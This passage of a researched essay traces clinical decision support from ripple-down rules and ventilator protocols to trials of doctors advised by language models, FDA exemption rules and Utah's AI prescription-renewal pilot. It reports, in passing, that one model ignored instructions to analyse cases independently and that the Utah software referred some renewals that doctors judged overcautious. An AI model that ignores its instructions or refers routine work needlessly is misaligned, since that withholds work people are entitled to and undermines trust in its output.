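Members of the group behind PEIRS founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method to other laboratories. Chemical pathologists at those laboratories learn to write their own rules in a few days. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* puts the median time to add a rule at a minute or two. One knowledge base of 3,000 rules took about 28 hours in its first year and about ten hours or less in each of the next seven. The total is at most about 98 hours, or just under two minutes per rule. The pathologist has already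 read the report and noticed what is wrong with the comment, so only the correction takes extra time. According to Richards, the time per rule does not increase as the knowledge base grows, whereas in conventional rule bases it does.

Pacific Knowledge Systems' software contains no medical knowledge when a laboratory buys it. The company's *Knowledge Builder User Guide Ver 8.2* (2021) specifies that each client's own experts set the criteria. An earlier manual, the *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Guide v8.0* (2017), explains how these experts control which reports leave the laboratory. The first time the program produces a particular report, an expert has to approve it. After that, the expert may let the program release none, some or all identical reports without a check.

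Laboratories have used this option extensively. Beamtree (2023), which sells the software, reports in a white paper covering 185 knowledge bases that 85.4% of reports went out without a manual check. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* discloses that Compton also has a small shareholding in Pacific Knowledge Systems. The 85.4% figure measures how much the experts trusted the program rather than how often it was right. Still, a laboratory that found serious mistakes in its unchecked reports could easily turn the checks back on, so the high rate is some evidence that the comments were acceptable.

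Checking fewer reports creates a new problem because the method depends on an expert noticing mistakes. Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to solve this with a program that warns when a case is unusual. For each chain of rules, the program records the range of values in the cases so far, including values that no rule mentions. Suppose Rule 1 has only applied to adults and a report arrives for a two-day-old baby. TSH is naturally high just after birth, so the usual comment could be badly wrong. The program flags the report for checking because the baby's age is outside the recorded range, even though no rule mentions newborns.

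In a first study, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand. The warnings caught every error, but about 40% of cases produced unnecessary warnings. In larger tests with a simulated expert, the warnings caught many errors but missed some. This approach partly answers Lipscombe. The program still cannot work out what a high TSH means in a newborn, but it can pass the case to someone who can, unless the unusual fact is missing from the form, as patient C's tablets were.

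Some laboratories had less success. CAP Today, an American magazine for pathologists, reported in November 2000 that clinicians mostly ignored shallow automatic comments. In the article, Bruce Friedman, a professor of pathology at the University of Michigan, called expert systems "the little [inference] engine that couldn't". His laboratory had succeeded only with rules for its own internal work.

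### Does this refute the argument about knowledge?

The Sydney programs refute the claim that knowledge depends too much on context for a rule base to work in daily medical practice. They are weaker evidence against the view that knowledge depends on context, since ripple-down rules assume that it does. People still decide what the facts mean in a new kind of case, and the program repeats their decision in similar cases.

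It is hard to tell how much the theory contributed to the success. A critic of this research pointed out in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* that an experiment was still needed to assess whether tools such as ripple-down rules are an effective response to situated cognition. A method that lets a specialist fix a mistake in two minutes would be useful even if experts did carry rules in their heads. GARVAN-ES1 ran for at least five years as a conventional rule base, perhaps because its field was narrow enough for ordinary maintenance to keep up, though with more effort. Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992) wrote in *Ripple down rules* that the most successful medical expert systems seemed to be those that interpreted laboratory data, which suggests that the choice of task also matters a great deal.

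The method worked less well when the program had to ask the user for missing information. Richards describes one such version. It gave poor results in unpublished simulations, apparently because one new answer could send the case down a different path and users could not easily predict the effect. The Sydney programs mostly avoided this problem because the data arrived with the sample.

### One instruction at the bedside

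A wrong ventilator setting can injure a patient within hours, a more direct danger than a wrong comment on a laboratory report, which may mislead a doctor. The rules from LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City applied to patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure in which the lungs fill with fluid and stiffen. A ventilator keeps these patients alive, but too much air or pressure damages their lungs. Staff have to adjust the size and rate of the breaths, the share of oxygen in the air, and the pressure left in the lungs between breaths.

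The ventilator rules ran on HELP, the hospital's own computer system. *Bringing HELP to the clinical laboratory*, by Clayton, Evans and colleagues, describes HELP as routinely used and explains how it interpreted laboratory data automatically. Staff were therefore already working with the system that ran the ventilator rules, whereas MYCIN required a separate visit to a terminal.

*An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* (2022) describes how Intermountain Healthcare, the hospital group that includes LDS, uses computerised ventilator protocols. After a physician orders the protocols for a patient, the computer proposes setting changes to a clinician, usually a respiratory therapist, who makes the final decision on each one. One set of rules adjusts oxygen and pressure to keep the oxygen in the patient's arterial blood between 55 and 68 millimetres of mercury. Other sets control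 the size and rate of the breaths and test whether the patient can breathe without help.

In an invented example, a patient is receiving air with 60% oxygen, and a blood sample shows an oxygen pressure of 82, well above the target. The computer displays an instruction to reduce the oxygen to 50%. The therapist can follow the instruction or decline it, for instance because the patient is about to be taken for a scan and she wants a margin of safety during the journey. If she reduces the oxygen and the next sample shows a pressure of 64, the setting stays at 50%. If the sample shows a pressure of 50, the computer proposes raising the oxygen again.

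The ventilator program has tighter control over decisions than MYCIN ever had. It selects the facts, reasons from them and proposes an exact setting, many times a day. But each decision is small, the therapist can refuse it immediately, and a blood sample soon shows whether it was right.

The LDS group developed its rules by trying them on patients and revising the logic when a clinician's objection exposed a fault. Unlike the registrar using PEIRS, a therapist could not change a rule herself and had to persuade the people who maintained it. It is unclear how often refusals led to a change once the rules had spread to other hospitals.

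### The trial in ten medical centres

The rules might have worked at LDS only because the people who wrote them were nearby, so moving them to another hospital was a test. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the group transferred them to a different computer system at King Drew Medical Center, a county hospital in Los Angeles. Staff there used them to treat five patients with ARDS in a pilot study.

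*Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation* (East, Heermann and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomised trial with 200 ARDS patients at ten medical centres across the United States. Staff managed one group's ventilators with computerised protocols and the other group's without them. The computers generated 38,546 instructions, and staff followed 94% of them.

| Outcome | Result with the protocols | p-value |
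|---|---|---|
| Survival | No significant difference | 0.49 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | No significant difference | 0.37 |
| Failure of several organs (severity score) | Significantly lower | 0.04 |
| Lung injury from overstretching | Significantly less frequent and less severe | Below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the protocols had no effect. The strongest result is for lung injury from overstretching, which ventilator settings can cause directly. The result for organ failure is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 and could more easily be due to chance, especially since the researchers tested several outcomes. With 200 patients, the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful increase or decrease in survival.

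The trial by East and colleagues scored only 4 out of 10 on PEDro, a database that rates the methods of physiotherapy trials. Allocation was random but not concealed, so staff might have known which group the next patient would join. The trial also did not meet PEDro's criterion that the groups be similar at the start. Nobody was blinded, although the people who judged the outcomes could have been, unlike the staff who received the instructions. The trial is good evidence that staff in many hospitals would follow the rules, and moderate evidence that the rules protected the lungs.

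As with ONCOCIN, a high acceptance rate does not show whether staff agreed with the advice. They refused about 6% of the instructions, some 2,300, so they were still making some decisions themselves. Following the protocols did not become automatic after the trial. As late as 2020, *Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence to lung-protective ventilation*, by Knighton, Kean and colleagues, examined what helped or hindered staff in following a computerised protocol.

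Other researchers went further and removed the person from the cycle. In *Ventilator Weaning*, Akhtar discusses a 2006 trial of a rule-based program inside the ventilator that gradually reduced the machine's support as patients recovered. These patients came off the ventilator and left intensive care sooner than those whose physicians managed the process in the usual way. More recently, Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reported a trial in which computer-guided ventilation shortened the time children with lung failure spent on the machine. These two results suggest that rule-based control can help patients on ventilators, even with little or no human judgement in each step.

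### Why these rules could take control

Both systems had a narrow task, but so did MYCIN. A narrow task makes a good rule base possible without making anyone use it.

The source of the data probably mattered more. PEIRS received its results from the laboratory, and the ventilator rules worked inside a hospital computer system, so staff did not have to answer 50 questions to get advice. This supports Szolovits and Pauker's practical explanation for the failure of earlier programs. It is also compatible with Lipscombe's, because measurements need less interpretation than a patient's story. An oxygen pressure of 82 means much the same whoever reads it, while "penicillin allergy" can mean many different things. We cannot tell from these two successes which explanation is better, because automatic measurements remove both the typing and most of the interpretation.

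Quick feedback helped both programs. With the ventilator, the next blood sample showed how the patient had responded. With PEIRS, a pathologist saw a bad comment before it left the laboratory and could correct the rule immediately. But the pathologist did not see what happened to the patient afterwards, so a comment that looked sensible but led to poor treatment might never have prompted a correction.

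PEIRS differs most clearly from MYCIN and ONCOCIN in that the pathologist using it could change its rules, whereas users of the other two had to wait for the builders to do so. The general practitioner who received the comment could not change the program, but she could ignore the comment and treat the patient as she saw fit. This was easier than overruling MYCIN, because the comment interpreted a test and did not replace her reasoning about the patient.

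The physician made a similar decision with the ventilator rules, because she had to order the protocols before they took effect. An oxygen pressure of 60 is acceptable for most patients with ARDS, but a patient who also has a serious head injury may need more oxygen to protect the brain. A physician who knows this can keep the patient off the standard protocol. If she orders it out of habit, the therapist has to catch the problem while checking each instruction.

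## Trials of doctors advised by language models

The ventilator rules covered one narrow task, whereas a language model can advise on almost any patient. Since 2023, several models have scored higher than doctors on written cases. Doctors still make the final decision, but if the model is right more often than the doctor, she will sometimes replace a good decision with a worse one when she rejects its advice.

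Suppose each case has one right answer, and the doctor never changes an answer that the model agrees with. Her final score is the model's score, plus the number of cases in which she keeps a right answer against wrong advice, minus the number in which she rejects right advice. In the earlier example of a program that was right in 70 cases out of 100, the first doctor scores 70 + 7 − 10 = 67. This satisfies Friedman's "fundamental theorem" but is below the program's own score.

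### GPT-4 and fifty doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 American doctors, run in November and December 2023. All of them could use ordinary references such as Google, and half could also use GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases, taken from the 105 that Berner and colleagues had used in 1994 to compare QMR with its rivals. Nobody had published these cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

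For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was two percentage points, with an uncertainty range from four points worse with GPT-4 to eight points better. GPT-4 alone, given the cases with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, had a median score of 92%. Among the doctors given GPT-4, all 22 whose transcripts survived had used it.

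The 92% is GPT-4's share of the available points, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. Of the 19 points for each case, only four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. The other 15 were for the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence about them. A doctor who recognised the disease at once and wrote down only two findings could therefore score lower than a model that wrote out every argument.

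Goh and colleagues thought that training doctors to write better prompts might help. Doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts, as in MYCIN's meningitis test. Goh and colleagues therefore warned against taking their result as support for letting a model diagnose without a doctor's oversight.

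### Treatment decisions and a newer model

GPT-4 was more useful for decisions about treatment than for diagnosis. In the group's 2025 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors, half of them using GPT-4, worked through five written cases. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, reports that the model raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. GPT-4 may have helped more with treatment because a treatment plan has many parts. A doctor who forgot to arrange a repeat blood test can add it when she sees it on the model's list, whereas accepting a new diagnosis may mean giving up her own.

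In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced 100 cases for measuring harmful advice. They adapted the cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists and other physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. In 2026, Wu and colleagues added a randomised trial with a much newer model, GPT-5.4.

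In the trial, 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The score combines precision (the share of recommended actions that were appropriate) with recall (the share of appropriate actions that the plan included). It gives more weight to errors that could cause severe harm.

In an invented example that leaves out the weights, the specialists consider ten actions appropriate. A doctor lists four of them and nothing else, so her precision is 100% and her recall 40%. The combined score, called F1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives her 2 × 1.0 × 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.57. A model lists nine of the ten, plus three inappropriate actions. Its precision is 75% and its recall 90%, so it scores 0.82, well above the doctor, even though a quarter of the actions it lists are inappropriate.

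The doctors scored higher with GPT-5.4, or with a free choice of tools, than without AI, but lower than many AI systems did alone. Some doctors never used the AI, and those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. The transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. If the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to them, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's answers in those conversations.

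Part of this gap may arise because doctors don't write down everything they do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and that many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor may routinely tell patients to come back if a fever returns without thinking of it as part of the plan. However, most severe errors were also omissions, so a doctor who doesn't read useful advice may miss something important.

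GPT-5.4 improved doctors' plans, whereas GPT-4 had not clearly improved their diagnoses. The type of task may explain this difference, because GPT-4 had already improved treatment plans, so it is unclear how much the newer model helped. In both the 2023 and the 2026 trials, doctors using a model scored lower than the best models did alone.

Small trials can also miss modest effects. Goh and colleagues planned their diagnostic trial to detect a difference of eight points. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial that needed 35 doctors in each group to detect a difference of 16%.

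Trials on written cases cannot show whether a language model's advice improves patients' outcomes. The randomised trial of AI Consult in Nairobi involved real patients. Decisions made with the tool were rated better, but there was no clear reduction in treatment failures.

### Who should answer first?

Critiquing programs give their advice after the doctor has made a judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared this order with the reverse in a randomised trial of seventy doctors between December 2024 and January 2025. They used GPT-4 with added instructions to work as a diagnostic partner. The cases and scoring were the same as in the 2023 trial. The paper cites ATTENDING and the critiquing version of ONCOCIN as earlier work on critique.

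In one group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the model, read its assessment and then wrote their answers. In the other, 43 doctors wrote their answers first and pasted them in with the case. The model then gave its own assessment and compared it with the doctors' answers, which they could then revise.

The doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising their answers, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the model's answer first scored about nine points higher, with an uncertainty range of one to 16 points. The model alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%.

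Everett and colleagues compared both groups with a baseline of 75%, which was the score of the 43 doctors' first answers rather than that of a separate control group. Some of these doctors' improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time. When they revised their answers, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The order affected the model as well. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had been given them and 3% when it had not.

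The critiquing version of ONCOCIN avoided this problem because its rules produced a plan without using the doctor's plan. A designer could make a language model's answer similarly independent by sending the model only the case and hiding its answer until the doctor has committed to her own.

The higher scores than in the 2023 trial suggest that the way a model works with doctors matters, since the cases and the family of models were the same. But the instructions and the doctors' experience with such tools also differed. In 2023, doctors could use the chatbot however they liked, while in the later trial a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. In the later trial, 39% of doctors used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in 2023.

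### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it directly by deliberately giving some doctors wrong advice and comparing their answers with those of doctors who received good advice. Otherwise, researchers have to wait for the model's own mistakes, which are rare if the model is good.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered accuracy even though the participants had been trained in AI. In their own study, Chanda, Wies and colleagues recorded what doctors did when the model made errors of its own, rather than planting errors.

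Researchers built CORA, a program that searches guidelines and textbooks and answers with citations. It ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model that a hospital can install on its own computers. In their study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own.

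Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their opinion of CORA's citations strongly influenced whether they followed its advice.

| What the doctor did | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Took CORA's right answer after getting the question wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
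| Kept her own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Suppose a pregnant woman has rosacea, a skin disease, and a model recommends doxycycline, an antibiotic that doctors normally avoid in pregnancy. The model cites a guideline that recommends doxycycline for rosacea. The cited passage is genuine and relevant, but it does not settle what to give a pregnant patient. A busy doctor who checks the citation may feel reassured.

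In Stanford's 1980 survey, doctors most wanted a program that could explain its reasoning. The results from CORA suggest that an explanation can also make bad advice harder to resist. However, the right-hand column of the table shows that doctors who found no support for a wrong answer nearly always rejected it, so checking the sources sometimes protected them.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The doctors also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely to think the citations supported CORA's. To show that citations cause the change, researchers would have to assign good and bad citations at random.

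Still, the counts allow a rough estimate of how the doctors' final say affected accuracy. CORA was right in about 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors' final answers were right in 608. Doctors kept their own right answer 31 times when CORA was wrong, but failed to take CORA's right answer 61 times when their own was wrong. Copying CORA every time would have produced about 36 more right answers overall, even though it would have lost the 31 that the doctors kept.

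A stronger model would give wrong advice less often. GPT-5 answered 92.7% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly, even without looking up sources. But Wu and colleagues warn that doctors may be more likely to accept errors from a system that is usually right. A doctor who has seen 50 good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### AMIE takes the history, the doctor signs the plan

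A model can also do much of the consultation before the doctor becomes involved. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using a version of AMIE, Google's medical conversation system, that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

AMIE questions the patient by text. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks further questions to tell them apart, and summarises what it has learned so that the patient can correct it. It is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, and a second program checks each reply for either before the patient sees it. AMIE then writes a note for a supervising doctor and drafts a message to the patient. The note follows the four-part format that Lawrence Weed devised: the patient's account, the measurable findings, an assessment and a plan.

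The doctor reads the note alongside a transcript of the conversation. She can edit any part of the note or the message, and nothing goes to the patient until she approves it. If the information is inadequate, she can arrange a follow-up consultation instead.

The researchers compared AMIE with 20 early-career primary care doctors and with a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. All took histories under the same restrictions from actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Experienced primary care doctors supervised the cases without knowing who had taken each history, and independent doctors rated the results.

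| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided giving individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Ranked the right disease first (automated rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the overall quality good after supervision | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

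AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning symptoms on a checklist for each scenario, against 40% and 52% for the two human groups. These comparisons favour AMIE because it was built for this way of working and the clinicians had no training in it. Doctors normally link their questions to a diagnosis and discuss it with the patient as they go. Vedadi and colleagues caution against using the results to judge clinicians in ordinary practice. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

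The supervisors' edits are better evidence about the value of the final say. The edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of AMIE's cases, and in 21.7% they made it worse. Edits improved the human groups' diagnoses more often, perhaps partly because those diagnoses had more room for improvement. Edits to AMIE's plans tended to worsen the choice of tests but improve the arrangements for follow-up.

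These ratings could miss some benefits of the edits. Supervisors corrected invented or misstated details and often added urgent referrals. In one case AMIE had overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor can catch such a mistake by comparing the note with the transcript.

Supervision took primary care doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study of AMIE. This figure is approximate because it comes from comparing two separate studies. Supervisors spent slightly longer on AMIE's cases than on those of the human groups because AMIE's notes were longer. In interviews, they said that reviewing and editing took considerable effort.

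The supervising doctor has full formal authority, but AMIE has chosen the questions, decided when to stop asking them and proposed the first plan. If a patient's chart lists a penicillin allergy and AMIE never asks what the reaction was, the answer will not be in the transcript. The doctor has to notice the gap and arrange a follow-up, which uses up some of the time the system saved. Several supervisors complained that they could not contact the patient directly.

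*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients who came to an academic primary care clinic with urgent concerns. AMIE took histories and presented possible diagnoses to the patients while people supervised the conversations live. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This is encouraging evidence that such conversations can be safe under supervision, but a feasibility study cannot show that patients receive better care than they would from a doctor alone. Live supervision also took up a person's time during the conversation, which the earlier design had avoided.

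### Can doctors lose the skill they need?

A doctor can use her final say well only if she recognises bad advice, and she may become worse at this if she seldom works without help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI used was a program that marks possible growths on the screen, not a language model.

*Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a 2025 observational study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. Before AI came into use, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they had become used to working with AI, the rate without it was 22.4%. If loss of skill caused the whole difference, it led doctors to miss every adenoma in about six more patients per 100.

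According to the review, a before-and-after comparison cannot establish this. The patients may have differed in the later period, or the doctors may have been busier. If doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining patients would also fall, even if nobody's skill had changed. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it.

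The doctor's experience may also matter. A beginner might learn from the marks on the screen, while an expert might stop searching so carefully. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) address both possibilities in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial with doctors at different levels of experience.

Finding a growth on a screen is a different skill from working out what a patient's story means, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about doctors who use language models. But the concern also applies to them. If a model writes the first plan for every patient, a young doctor may approve thousands of plans without having made many of her own.

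### Better use of advice, or fewer refusals?

One reading of these trials is that doctors need better ways to use the advice. Doctors asked GPT-5.4 few questions and left out recommendations that would have improved their plans. Those using GPT-4 scored higher when researchers gave them a structured way of working with it than when they had an ordinary chatbot. On this view, the gap between doctors using a model and the model alone should shrink as the tools improve and doctors learn to use them.

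The other reading is that letting the doctor make the final decision sometimes lowers accuracy, and that a better interface will not entirely solve this. CORA's users saw its answer and read its sources, but they still rejected many correct answers. AMIE's supervisors had the transcript, the note and time to edit, but their changes to the diagnosis did more harm than good. Doctors cannot always tell when they are right to disagree with an adviser that performs better than they do.

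I think both readings are right about written cases, but they are less informative about the wards, because in most of these tests the doctor and the model had much the same facts. A doctor at the bedside may also know that the patient is confused, cannot afford the drug or misunderstood the question. Her final say should be most valuable when she knows such things and the model does not, and a test that gives both the same text cannot measure that value.

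Researchers could test this by letting doctors examine real patients while the model receives only the notes. Each time a doctor rejected the advice, she would record whether she knew a fact the model lacked or had judged the same facts differently. Independent experts could then check whether the first kind of rejection was right more often than the second. When doctors at Stanford used ONCOCIN, they disliked having to justify small changes of dose, so researchers should ask for a reason only when the disagreement could affect the patient.

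## Law on who decides: the US test for advice software and Utah's prescription pilot

In most of the trials, doctors had the final say because the researchers arranged it that way. In ordinary practice, the law affects who decides. US federal law exempts some advice software from regulation as a medical device, provided a doctor can review the basis of the advice. Utah has allowed a company to test software meant to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

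### Four conditions for the exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took certain decision-support programs out of the definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, restates the test, which has four conditions:

1. The program does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory testing devices, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
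2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's details or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

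A program that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA's device rules can apply to it. These rules still cover device software intended for patients or caregivers, according to the FDA's notice of its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

The fourth condition matters most for decision control. It concerns what the software's maker intends, so a company can meet it by displaying good reasons for every recommendation, even if the doctors who buy the program never read them.

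### A dose rule and a fluent reason

A rule-based dose adviser like ONCOCIN could meet the fourth condition fairly easily. Its screen might recommend 135 milligrams and show the rule it used, which is to restart at 75% of the previous dose after an aborted cycle. The doctor can confirm from the chart that the cycle was aborted and that the last dose was 180 milligrams. If the screen also cites the protocol, she can check the 75% there. Without that citation, she could confirm only that the program had followed its rule, as with MYCIN's explanations.

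A language model might recommend the same dose and write that the protocol calls for 75% after an aborted cycle. The doctor can check that sentence in the same way. But ONCOCIN displays the rule that produced the dose, whereas the model's sentence is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at 135.

Suppose this patient is taking a drug combination that the 75% rule does not cover. A correctly written rule base would not apply the rule, but the model might recommend 135 milligrams and quote the protocol accurately. A doctor who checks only that the quotation is genuine will miss the mistake, as doctors using CORA often did.

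Whether the model passes therefore depends on what "basis" means. A model that cites good sources could pass if it means the evidence for a recommendation, but hardly any language model could if it means the process that produced the recommendation. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, another law firm's summary, advises companies that software is probably exempt if its reasoning is clear enough for a clinician to evaluate, and probably a device if it "obscures its logic". This does not settle the question, because a model can give a clear argument while the calculation behind it stays hidden.

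The first meaning is more useful to the doctor, who needs to know whether the dose is right. But under that meaning, reviewing the basis has to include looking for facts the stated reason leaves out, which takes longer than reading the reason.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's guidance, which is not binding, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions. The January 2026 version replaced one from September 2022. Critics of the older version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions that were not in the statute and held back useful products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

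The main change concerns programs that give one recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA will now use "enforcement discretion" if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, which means it does not intend to enforce the device rules against that program. The four conditions stay the same, as ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* also reports.

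The new policy suits a program that calculates a dose from a protocol, since there may be only one correct answer. It suits ONCOCIN's vincristine problem less well, because the protocol left the doctor a choice of drugs. A company that wants to show a single recommendation has to judge beforehand that no other recommendation would be appropriate for the patients it covers. Lipscombe would object that this judgement often depends on circumstances only the doctor knows.

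Katten also expects device regulation for software that issues time-critical directives. The ventilator rules from Salt Lake City would probably fall into this group, despite their good results. A poor program that advises on less urgent decisions and shows its reasons might be exempt, because exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the advice, not on how good it is.

### Renewing a prescription in Utah

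Normally, only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription in the United States. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. The office can sign agreements that relax a state rule for one product for a limited time, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the relevant regulator must also agree. In October 2025, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. The signed text, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes how a renewal should work.

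The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise, the software asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. It then either sends the pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

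The agreement lists 192 drugs, including many common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, and several contraceptives. It also lists apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. The software may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot also excludes injectables, drugs for attention deficit disorder and pain management drugs, although the agreement's list contains ibuprofen, naproxen and other ordinary painkillers.

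Doctors' review of the software's decisions is supposed to shrink in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Press accounts describe this plan differently. Becker's Hospital Review puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions per drug class. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so that version would require 2,250 early reviews.

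Reviewing a sample of renewals can show how often the software makes mistakes, but it protects few of the patients affected by them. Suppose the software makes 2,000 renewals in a month and ten are unsafe. A 10% sample would contain 200 renewals and, on average, one of the unsafe ones. By the time a doctor found it, the patient might have been taking the drug for weeks.

### Who answers for a bad renewal?

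The agreement does not limit an injured patient's right to sue Doctronic, and it makes the company responsible for running and monitoring the software. Doctronic must also protect the state office and the licensing division against claims arising from the pilot. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the company has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician.

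A doctor's name can still appear on the prescription. The licensing division has agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician who was only the named prescriber on a renewal and had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a clinician who made no decision, but it means the named prescriber may not have judged whether the patient should have the drug.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, thought the contract was unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. Insurance pays for a claim, but a court might still have to decide what counts as negligence when software made the choice. In an undated set of slides, *Healthcare AI*, the state later listed clearer liability terms among its improvements to the pilot.

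### The evidence before and during the pilot

To support its application, Doctronic cited a study, co-written by its two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The second figure received a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence of how well the software handles renewals. An urgent-care visit usually starts with a new complaint, such as a sore throat, while a renewal depends on whether a drug that someone has taken for months is still safe and useful. Since the plans matched more often than the diagnoses, two plans could apparently count as matching even when they were for different diagnoses.

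The results from the pilot's first five months are more relevant. TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both report them as percentages, which work out roughly as follows for every 100 requests.

| Software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Refer to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9 (thought the referral overcautious) |

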